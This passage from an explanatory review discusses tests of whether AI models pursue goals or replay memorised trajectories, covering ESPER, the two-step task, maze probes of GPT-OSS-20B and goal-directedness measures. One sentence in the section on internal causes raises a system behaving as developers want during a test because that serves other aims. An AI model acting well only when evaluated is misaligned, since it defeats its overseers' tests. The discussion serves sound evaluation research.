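A Decision Transformer's input can include earlier steps, so the tester could put the walk from A to H before the new run. In training, however, its input was always one continuous run, so the jump from H back to S would itself be unfamiliar. Lampinen and colleagues found that retrieved episodes helped only agents that had learned to use them in training. A fair test therefore needs a model trained with several episodes in its context, including cases where the same exit led to different places at different times. The tester should also start the model in A and check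 that it uses the exit correctly when H is the goal.

Even then, the model might go from S to A for H only because A and H appear together in its context. The request for G is harder to pass through association alone, since the model has to avoid a room that the added record has made prominent. For comparison, the tester can run the same test with a record that shows the old exit.

Further training on walks that begin in A can also expose the agent to the change, but as in the devaluation test, a reactive policy would keep going to A because of the old records.

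### Heavier objects

A robot model can get information about a change from its instruction or its cameras. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tested both by changing the weight of objects in LIBERO. In one task, Xu used the phrase "the full carton of milk" in the instruction and raised the carton's mass from 31.7 to 308.9 grams. Two control conditions kept the original mass and used "the carton of milk" or "the empty carton of milk" instead. For open mugs and bowls, Xu kept the instruction the same and added visible coffee or soup, along with its mass. Six models attempted 23 such tasks, 20 times in each condition.

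When the instruction said the container was full, SmolVLA's success fell from 71 to 12 percent and OpenVLA's from 81 to 49 percent. Most of this drop had little to do with weight. In the controls, rewording the instruction alone lowered success nearly as much, and no model's success rate was more than 8 points lower with a full container than with one described as empty.

With visible contents, π0-FAST fell from 93 to 74 percent and π0.5 from 90 to 77 percent. Xu did not test visible coffee at the original weight, so these drops could come from the unfamiliar picture, the extra weight or both.

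Success alone can't show whether a model adjusted its movement, so Xu also compared the ten movement commands that followed the moment when the gripper began to close:

R = average difference between runs in two conditions / average difference between runs within a condition.

A value near 1 means the new condition changed the commands no more than repeating a run does. People lift heavier objects later and more slowly, but most models had values near 1. SmolVLA lifted more slowly after the instruction changed, even when the new instruction described the container as empty. π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted a mug or bowl faster when it was visibly full.

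Xu concludes that the models don't reliably use physical properties to adapt their movements. The commands support this, but even a planner could keep the same lift if it worked at both weights. In the instruction test, π0.5 never lost more than 5 points, so its usual lift was nearly always good enough.

The models also had little chance to learn about weight from LIBERO, because it gives every object the same density and its demonstrations never include two equally large objects of different weights. Before any training on LIBERO, the models' internal activity did contain some information about weight. From the activity for two objects' names, Xu could tell which object was heavier with about 69 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Training on robot data had weakened this signal, which was stronger in the vision and language models that the robot models were built from.

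Xu's title asks whether such models "simply replay learned behaviors." An unchanged lift would be consistent with trajectory replay, but equally consistent with a reactive policy if training never required it to lift a full carton differently.

### Language models and changed links

A language model can learn from one sentence that an exit has been rerouted. CogEval, published by Momennejad and colleagues in 2023, was an early study of cognitive maps in language models. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023), which proposes dividing planning among several modules, cites it under a title ending in "No emergent planning." The models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, so that conclusion is mainly of historical interest.

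Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied how newer models store relationships they have just read. They gave 11 open models statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol," then asked about Alice and Carol. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could work out the unstated relationship, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on prior knowledge of the names.

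The researchers then replaced the internal activity for "Beth" with the activity for "Eve" from a prompt about another family. The model now treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It had apparently stored the family relationships separately from the names.

The finding most relevant to changed routes is that the models mostly stored each stated relationship as a separate link and joined the links when a question required it. This is closer to storing T and computing the rest on demand than to storing M. If language models store information about doors the same way, correcting one link should change every route that uses it.

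Qin and colleagues did not test this. Their problems had only two links, neither link changed partway through, and the models never had to choose a route. To test it directly, one could list the doors in a building whose rooms have invented names, say that one door now leads somewhere else, and ask the model for its first move toward each of two goals. The old link would still be in the context, so the model would also have to follow the later statement over the earlier one.

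### When the action stops mattering

The dynamics can also change so that an action becomes unnecessary. In *contingency degradation*, the outcome starts to come as often without the action as with it. Suppose a rat gets a pellet after one lever press in ten. The experimenter then begins to deliver free pellets too, in one out of ten moments when the rat isn't pressing. The pellets are as good as before and follow a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes a difference:

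p(pellet | press) − p(pellet | no press) = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

When free pellets are introduced, a rat that presses because it has learned that pressing produces pellets should press less, while a rat that presses out of habit should carry on. Such a drop in pressing is the evidence that the belief criterion requires. But free pellets can also reduce pressing by filling the rat up and keeping it busy eating, so the experimenter needs a second action that earns a different food, as with devaluation.

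The test doesn't separate planning from the use of a predictive map. Musial and colleagues point out that an agent with such a map looks goal-directed in both contingency degradation and devaluation, because the change comes right after the action. Molinero and colleagues used the test in people and detected no habits.

Bayes' rule predicts how often an outcome-conditioned model will press after training on records in which pellets do or do not depend on pressing. Suppose the recorded rats press in 60 percent of moments. If pellets come only after presses, a model asked for a pellet always presses. If pellets come equally often whether or not the rat presses, p(pellet | press) equals p(pellet), the two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, and the model presses 60 percent of the time. Its pressing declines, as a goal-directed rat's would, but only to the rate in the records, however tiring or pointless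 pressing has become.

### Luck mistaken for control

Requests can also mislead a model when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose one action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The recorded players chose each action half of the time, so a score of 2 appears in 5 percent of the records. For a model asked for 2,

p(gamble | score of 2) = 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1.

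The model always gambles and scores 0.2 on average, while the sure action scores 1. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because every score of 2 in them comes from a gamble.

This example is not an entirely fair test, because only the gamble can score 2, and a user who wants exactly 2 should want the model to gamble. But users of score-conditioned models usually request a very high score because they want good play on average.

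An example by Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, leaves no such excuse. It has three actions, which the recorded players chose equally often. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half of the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is a gamble that never pays exactly 1. Of the records with a score of 1, two-thirds used the sure action and one-third the bad gamble. A model asked for 1 therefore takes the bad gamble a third of the time and averages

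⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17,

even though an action that guarantees the requested score is available.

Requests for places have the same weakness. Suppose A's exit leads to G one time in ten and otherwise to H, where the walk ends. A hundred recorded walkers go from S to A, and ten of them reach G. Another ten go through B and C, and all of them reach G. The records labeled G are then split evenly between the two routes. A model asked for G will choose A half the time and arrive in only 55 percent of its runs, although going through B would always work.

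Paster and colleagues prove when a request is safe from this problem. They assume unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly. A model can then achieve outcome z reliably exactly when

p(next state | history) = p(next state | history, outcome z),

where the history includes the actions so far. In other words, knowing how a recorded run ended must not help anyone predict how the environment responded along the way. The gamble that pays 2 violates this condition. A player who gambles wins with probability 0.1, but among the records that ended with a score of 2, every gamble won.

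Most standard tests don't reveal when an agent is relying on memorized trajectories. Paster and colleagues note that the Atari games and simulated walking tasks are deterministic or nearly so, and that replaying a promising sequence of actions can solve a deterministic task. Tasks with random outcomes are therefore also useful for detecting trajectory replay. In the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appear at random, so a stored sequence of moves soon stops fitting the board. A reactive policy avoids this problem because it chooses each move based on the current board.

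### Removing luck from the label

Paster and colleagues fix the problem by changing the label on each trajectory. Their method, ESPER, first sorts the recorded trajectories into groups. One network assigns the groups and is trained to make them informative about the players' actions. A second network is trained to predict the environment's next state from the group, and the first is penalized whenever the group improves that prediction. The groups therefore reflect what the players did rather than how lucky they were. ESPER then labels each trajectory with the average score of its group and trains an ordinary outcome-conditioned model on these labels.

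In the example with the sure action and the gamble, all the gambles would form one group labeled 0.2, and all the sure choices would form another labeled 1. The highest label is now 1, so a model asked for that label takes the sure action.

The researchers compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with CQL, a conventional method that estimates the value of actions. The best possible average score is 1 in every task.

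| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent neglected the rightmost column 20 percent of the time, and some of the recorded wins came from a player who always used that column. The size of ESPER's advantage is uncertain here, because the paper also reports a best average of 0.2 for the Decision Transformer, a win rate of about 60 percent. The result for 2048 is clearer. Increasing the data from 250,000 to five million steps did not improve the Decision Transformer, while ESPER's scores came closer to the ones requested.

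CQL handles the simple gamble as well as ESPER does because it estimates average values, which count losses along with wins. The estimates that Lei and colleagues give their model should also help. In Paster and colleagues' example, the sure action reaches a score of 1 with probability 1 and the bad gamble does so with probability ½, so requesting the highest probability selects the sure action. An earlier method by Paster's team commits to a whole sequence of actions, so the model can't react to chance outcomes.

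ESPER needs a reasonably good predictor of the environment, and training two networks against each other can be unstable. Different runs can also sort the same records into different groups, which affects the final performance. Paster and colleagues tested ESPER only on target scores, not on other kinds of requests such as images of a goal.

The repair also leaves the model as inflexible as before when the dynamics change. ESPER uses what it learns about the environment to prepare the training labels, but the trained model still maps a state and a requested return to an action. If the sure action stopped giving a return of 1 after training, a model asked for 1 would probably keep choosing it until it was retrained on new games with recomputed labels.

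## What pattern of results would show that a model has goals

A model that only replays memorized trajectories would fail nearly every test described so far, so replay is the easiest explanation to rule out. A reactive policy, a predictive map and planning are harder to tell apart because no single test gives a different result for each. The table lists the first response that each explanation predicts, provided the model has evidence of the change.

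| Test | Trajectory replay | Reactive policy | Predictive map | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New start partway along a recorded route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Start and goal connected only by joining records | Fails | Depends on how the network extrapolates | Passes if past behavior links the two | Passes |
| Usual door closed | Repeats the old route | Makes the old move or one close to it | Makes the old move until it has relearned | Takes the way around |
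| Target moved | Goes to the old place | Adjusts about as far as training varied the position | Passes once it registers the new place | Passes |
| Place that nobody requested in training | Fails | Depends on how the network extrapolates | Passes if past behavior often led there | Passes |
| Outcome devalued | Repeats the old route | Makes the old move | Changes its move | Changes its move |
| Exit rerouted two or more moves ahead | Repeats the old route | Makes the old move | Makes the old move | Changes its move |

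Counting only passes and failures discards some of this information. If the model still walks to A after the exit has moved, it has made the mistake that a stored rule or a stored map predicts. None of the four explanations predicts that it will bump into walls, so if it does, something else is probably wrong.

### Combining three results

Suppose a tester considers replay, a reactive policy and planning equally likely and runs three of the tests. The chances of passing in this table are invented.

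| Test | Replay | Reactive policy | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New start | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Joined route | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Changed dynamics | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 |

The model passes with the new start and fails the other two tests. If the results are independent of one another under each explanation, the probability of this pattern is a product:

- replay: 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.090
- reactive policy: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.770
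- planning: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.914, gives probabilities of about 0.10 for replay, 0.84 for a reactive policy and 0.06 for planning.

Suppose instead that a planner of this size often gets lost, and would pass the joined-route test with probability 0.3 and the changed-dynamics test with probability 0.2. Its product rises to 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, and the probability of planning after the same two failures is about 0.37. This difference illustrates the capability confound, because the model's behavior is the same in both calculations and only the tester's estimate of how well such a planner would perform has changed.

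The planner's assumed ability matters less when the model passes. If the model passes all three tests, the probability that it is planning is 0.99 assuming an able planner and 0.92 assuming a weak one.

One weak point in the calculation is its assumption that the tests are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the training data contained near copies of all three test routes. If it did, replay and a reactive policy would each pass every test with probability 0.9. The probability of planning after three passes is then only 0.77, because a single leak could explain all three.

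The other weak point is the list of explanations, because the calculation divides the probability only among the explanations on the list. If the model passes the first two tests and fails the third, planning has a probability of 0.71. If we add a predictive map to the list, and it would pass the three tests with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the probability of planning falls to 0.25 and the map gets 0.65.

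### Separating weakness from rigidity

A tester who does not know how able the planner is can also run the model on a familiar route of the same length, which for S to H means three moves with the same number of doors to choose from. If the prior probability of planning is split evenly between the able planner and the weak one, passing the new start and failing the other two tests gives planning a probability of 0.25. The weak planner would complete the familiar route with probability 0.3, and every other hypothesis predicts success with probability 0.9. If the model completes it, the probability of planning drops to 0.11, because the model has shown that it doesn't get lost on routes of that length.

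To narrow down the fault further, the tester can check separately whether the model can go from S to C, go from C to H, and identify which room it is in and which doors are open. If it can do all of this but still can't get from S to H, it is failing to combine the two routes. For a navigation model, that is fairly direct evidence against planning. It is weaker evidence against having a goal, since a rat can want food at the end of a maze that is too hard for it.

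Before the test, the tester should search the training data for near copies of the test routes. Exact matches of start and goal are easy to find, but a reactive policy can also reuse a route from a mirrored maze or from a start one square away. The tester can measure the distance from each test route to the closest recorded one and see whether success falls as that distance grows. Testers outside the developer usually can't search a large language model's training data, so they have to generate new layouts at random.

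Scoring only first responses guards against a different leak, which comes from the test itself.

### How repeated tests teach the answer

Psychologists and neuroscientists often test for planning with hundreds of short trials instead of one probe. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) examines the most popular of these designs, the two-step task. In the paper's simplified version, the subject chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state a in 80 percent of trials and to state b in the rest, and action B does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials.

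Suppose the subject chooses A, reaches state b by an unusual transition and gets a reward. A subject that repeats rewarded actions will choose A again, while a planner will switch to B, because b now looks better and B usually leads there. Researchers therefore take switching after an unusual, rewarded transition as a sign of planning.

A subject can produce the same switch by following a fixed rule, "after a reward in b, choose B," without considering where B leads. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that learned such rules from rewards alone. It showed the supposed sign of planning and earned more reward than agents that learned only the value of each action. Checking the influence of earlier trials distinguishes this agent from a planner, since only the last trial affects its choice. A more elaborate agent kept a running estimate of which state was currently better and had a fixed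 response for each state. Its choices depended on many past trials, much as a planner's do, and it earned about as much reward as a planner.

Even an agent that ignored the transitions could show the sign in this version. When such an agent already prefers the better action, it tends to be rewarded after common transitions but not after rare ones, and it tends to repeat that action whatever happened on the last trial. In the analysis, the repetition then looks like an effect of the combination of transition and reward. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the last choice was the better one removed the false result.

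Akam and colleagues could tell their elaborate agent from a planner by fitting models to 10 simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each. Real experiments are much smaller, and people typically do about 200 trials. People are also less likely to have picked up the agent's rules in such short training, because the rules take long experience to learn, so overtrained animals are more of a worry.

As remedies, they suggest less training, brain recordings, and occasional reversals of the transitions, so that A starts leading mostly to b. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports an experiment that used these reversals. After a reversal, a fixed rule that chooses the next action based on where the last reward was found will choose the wrong action, while a planner only has to update its knowledge of where the actions lead.

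A model can learn a rule as fixed as any habit, either in training or during the test. Practicing with changing exits to prepare for a test of changed dynamics may teach it "if the context shows A opening onto H and the request is H, go to A." Testers can guard against this by rerouting some exits in training and others in the test, or by putting the test change farther from the choice than any change in training.

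### A language model in rotated mazes

Arghal and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence about one model, GPT-OSS-20B. They asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible on grids 7 to 15 squares wide. To test whether it favored particular layouts, they mirrored each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes preserve the number of walls and the length of the best route, so the original and altered grids are matched for difficulty. Across 300 pairs of grids, neither the success rate nor the share of optimal moves changed significantly (p-values from 0.18 to 0.95).

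A p-value of 0.18 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 18 percent of the time. There may still be a real difference, because a small or noisy experiment can miss one. Suppose accuracy differs by 1 point on average between original and rotated grids, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 30 points. With 30 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −9.7 to 11.7 points, so rotation might not lower accuracy at all or might lower it by about 10 points. With 300 pairs, the interval runs from −2.4 to 4.4. Neither result is significant, but only the larger experiment supports the claim that rotation changes accuracy by less than 5 points. A tester who wants to claim equality should choose such a limit in advance and show that the whole interval lies within it.

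An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If the original grids were already randomly oriented, rotating them gives another set of the same kind. A model that had memorized some grids would do worse on those after rotation and better on others that became familiar ones. This would show up as larger performance differences between each grid and its rotated version than between repeated runs on the same grid.

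Still, the result is evidence against a general preference for one direction, such as the habit of always moving right that might explain the CoinRun agent's behavior, but not against a reactive policy that bases its moves on the map.

The next experiments added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key in 67 percent of runs. That choice adds no steps, so it is compatible with the assigned goal. Measuring how often the model takes the same route without a key would show how much the key affects the choice. The wasted moves are harder to reconcile with that goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the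 model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt also explained how keys and doors work even when no door was present, which may have made the key look relevant.

Some moves that are wrong in the real maze may be right in the maze as the model represents it internally, so counting every wrong move against the model could be too strict. To check this, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The reconstruction got about 70 percent of the squares right and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this reconstructed maze. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9 percent were right in the reconstructed one.

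This avoids the capability confound by separating a model that misreads the maze from one that isn't heading for the goal. But the figure needs a baseline. A square offers only four moves, and often two of them are equally good, so even a random mistake in the real maze will sometimes be right in the reconstruction. Conversely, 61 to 87 percent of the moves that were wrong in the reconstructed maze, depending on grid size, were right in the real one, so the reconstruction evidently misses some of what the model uses.

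Another trained network predicted the model's upcoming moves from its internal activity. After the model had reasoned, the network predicted the next move correctly 66 percent of the time. Before the reasoning, the network predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. The model's activity therefore contains some information about its route several moves ahead, although a strong habit could also make those moves predictable.

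Reading information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. The researchers replaced the activity in one layer with activity from a run where the goal or the model was in a different place, and the next move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Replacing the activity in all layers at once always changed the move, but this swaps in so much of the other run that it doesn't reveal which part mattered. There is better evidence that the taxi model uses the information, because editing a single signal for its position or direction changed its turns.

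### Two measures of goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to express how goal-directed a system is as a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They write the goal as a *utility function* U, which gives each result a score. For a single decision, the predicted behavior is

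π_β(a | s) = exp(β × E[U | a, s]) / Σ_{a′} exp(β × E[U | a′, s]).

This is the probability of action a in situation s. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. Among all ways of behaving that reach a given average score, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. If π is the system's actual behavior and it has n actions to choose from, its *maximum entropy goal-directedness* is

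MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)].

For a run with many decisions, the measure adds up such terms, with predictions that take later decisions into account.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction also gives that direction 80 percent, so the mouse scores

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 + log 2 = 0.19.

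A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two directions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because the cheese's location predicts its behavior equally well. A system that can't affect the result scores zero.

MacDermott and colleagues note that, for a system that takes instructions, the utility function must be able to depend on the instruction. For example, room C in the six-room building has three doors, to B, G and H. Suppose a model in C always moves to the room that the user requests, and the user requests G and H equally often. If the goal is "be in G", the best prediction is that the model goes to G half the time and through each of the other doors a quarter of the time, which gives a score of 0.06. If the goal is "be in the requested room", the model scores log 3 = 1.10, the maximum. An observer who left out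 the request would therefore conclude that the model was barely pursuing a goal, even though it always did what the user asked.

A reactive policy would also score 1.10. The measure describes behavior only in the situations the system meets, so testers have to include closed doors and rerouted exits to separate the explanations. The score also depends on ability, since a planner that often gets lost is harder to predict from its goal.

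Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, build the control for ability into the measure:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_c] − E[R_random]).

Here R_π is the model's score, R_random is the score from random actions, and R_c is the score the model could get by fully using its capabilities c. Suppose a random pair of blocks makes a tower 15 cm high, and a model that measures as well as it can would build one of 18 cm. If it builds one of 17 cm, its GD is 2/3. A less capable model that could build a tower of at most 17 cm gets a GD of 1 for the same tower.

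To estimate R_c, the researchers tested each skill on its own. In one subtask, the model had to find the height of a single block from noisy measurements, with no limit on how many it took. A simulation then combined the model's typical errors into R_c, the score it should get on the whole task. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block in the whole task than in the measurement subtask. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a worse tower.

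Most of the eight models, all from before summer 2025, fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but it still fell clearly short. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the test measures a stable property of each model.

Everitt and colleagues interpret the gap as unwillingness to use an ability. This assumes that the model knows how to combine the subtasks, which they checked by inspecting its reasoning. A test of joined routes can't assume this, because the ability to combine is what it is testing. A reactive policy can walk from S to C and from C to H and still fail to reach H from S. The policy would score low on willingness even though it lacks the ability to combine the two routes. A high score doesn't establish flexible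 goal pursuit either, since a model that perfectly replays a stored route on a familiar task has a GD of 1.

### What behavior leaves open

Each probe tests one kind of change, and its result may not extend to others. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that complete knowledge of a system's behavior in one environment may not be enough to predict what it will do in another. This holds even when the system always chooses what it believes to be best, the observer knows what the system is trying to maximize, and the system's beliefs about the results of its actions are correct in the original environment.

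In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure is either normal or abnormal. The designers then consider using it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. The paper gives two sets of beliefs about how the body works, and both fit everything observed so far. Working through the equations for the new patients gives these chances of a good outcome:

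| Beliefs of the AI | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second set | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first set of beliefs would choose the second treatment, and one with the second set would choose the first, although both have the same goal. An observer couldn't predict which treatment the AI would choose, however long they watched it treat the original patients.

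An observer can sometimes rule out a choice. For two treatments d and d*, the smallest advantage that the AI could believe d to have over d* is

P_d(z, good) + P_{d*}(z, bad) − 1,

where z is the blood pressure that the drug produces, and each term is the share of the original patients who had this blood pressure and the stated result under that treatment. If the sum is positive, the AI will not choose d*. In the example it comes to −0.4 for one order of the treatments and −0.8 for the other, so nothing can be excluded. The sum can be positive only if z was already common before the change. This pulls against a condition of a fair probe, which is that the situation should be new. A test close to training allows a firm prediction about a planner, but a reactive policy is also likely to pass it.

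Bellot and colleagues consider an observer who only watches, and so must guess how a model would behave if its environment changed. A tester can close doors and reroute exits to see that behavior directly, and can choose changes for which rival beliefs imply different behavior. Such tests narrow the range of possible behavior but don't eliminate it, because some changes will always remain untried.

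Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to the measures themselves. They imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese, where no route is better than another, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse wherever it goes. MEG gives zero in the first case, and Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so every way of behaving is equally directed at the cheese. But a score of zero can mean only that the maze provides no evidence, and the remedy is to test the mouse in a maze where its choices matter.

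Their point about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and each of these goals could be specified further. Experiments can distinguish between alternatives that someone lists, as Langosco and colleagues did when they offered their maze agent a yellow gem and a red line, but not between all the descriptions that fit. A claim that a model has the goal of reaching G is therefore always relative to some alternatives, which a careful tester names.

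The last case has two mice that react to each other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse has to guess which. The calculations quickly become too large to carry out. This problem doesn't arise for a single model in a building where nothing else reacts to it.

### Who has the goal

These measures depend on what it means to have a goal, which is disputed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that an observer may credit a system with goals and beliefs when doing so helps predict its behavior. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. Describing the bear this way helps people anticipate what bears may do as the climate changes. MEG turns Dennett's standard into a formula, and the working definition used so far resembles that standard.

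Rajcic and Søgaard argue that Dennett's standard gives up on objective measurement. Several descriptions of the same system can each predict well in their own context, so a score reflects how well a description fits rather than a property of the system. The best reply is that descriptions can be tested against each other. Before a probe, one person predicts the model's first move from the goal of reaching G, and another predicts it from a list of the routes in the training data. Each person chooses a description but has no control over the model's move. If the goal-based predictions are consistently more accurate on changes that their supporters did not select, that is a fact about the model. If two goals lead to the same prediction in every feasible test, Dennett's standard gives no reason to prefer either.

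Other philosophers require goal-directed behavior to have an internal cause. In the tradition that Rajcic and Søgaard trace to Donald Davidson, a person acts for a reason only if that reason, made up of beliefs and desires, causes the action. Heyes and Dickinson require something similar of animals with their criteria of desire and belief. This requirement also has a practical justification. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with other aims might behave as its developers want during a test because doing so serves those aims. Its behavior would then be evidence for the wrong goal, and only its internal workings could reveal the difference.

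Rajcic and Søgaard object that the same goal can take very different forms in different systems. They cite recordings from mice in which cells tracked the animal's progress through a task, with no need for a stored representation of the goal. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence about larger models, because information that is hard to extract from the weights may be easy to read from a network's activity as it runs.

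A weaker version of the requirement avoids these objections. The system must have some internal state, in whatever form, that can be changed to direct it toward a different outcome without affecting its other abilities. This state could be a stored picture of the outcome or a tracker of progress toward it. The taxi model's goal compass meets this condition, although nothing shows that the model plans how to reach its goal, which is a separate matter.

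The objection that applies most directly to outcome-conditioned models is that they only work toward whatever outcome the user requests. If the user asks for G, the model goes to G, and if the user then asks for H, it turns around. It seems odd to say that the model had the goal of reaching G when that goal lasted only as long as one input.

But people often take on goals in this way. A taxi driver has no wish of his own to be at the station, but when a passenger asks to go there, reaching it becomes his goal for the ride, and he will find another street if the usual one is closed. By the same reasoning, the model and the request together have the goal of reaching G, while the model alone has at most the standing goal of bringing about what the user requests. The two scores in room C, 0.06 and 1.10, reflect this difference.

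A goal of the model's own would have to show up across different requests. The pull of the useless key is a weak example, because no instruction asked for the key. The CoinRun agent's run to the wall is a stronger one, because the agent had no request to follow. A tester could also change the request halfway through a trial. A model that only follows requests should turn toward the new target at once. If it registered the new request but kept heading for the old target, or made the same detour whatever the user asked for, the current request would not explain that behavior.

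Even the claim that an outcome-conditioned model has a standing goal of fulfilling requests needs evidence, because training only teaches the model to predict recorded actions. In most tests, predicting those actions also fulfills the request, but the two can require different actions when outcomes depend partly on luck. In the example by Paster and colleagues, a perfect predictor of the records sometimes takes the bad gamble, whereas a system trying to obtain the requested score would always pick the sure action.
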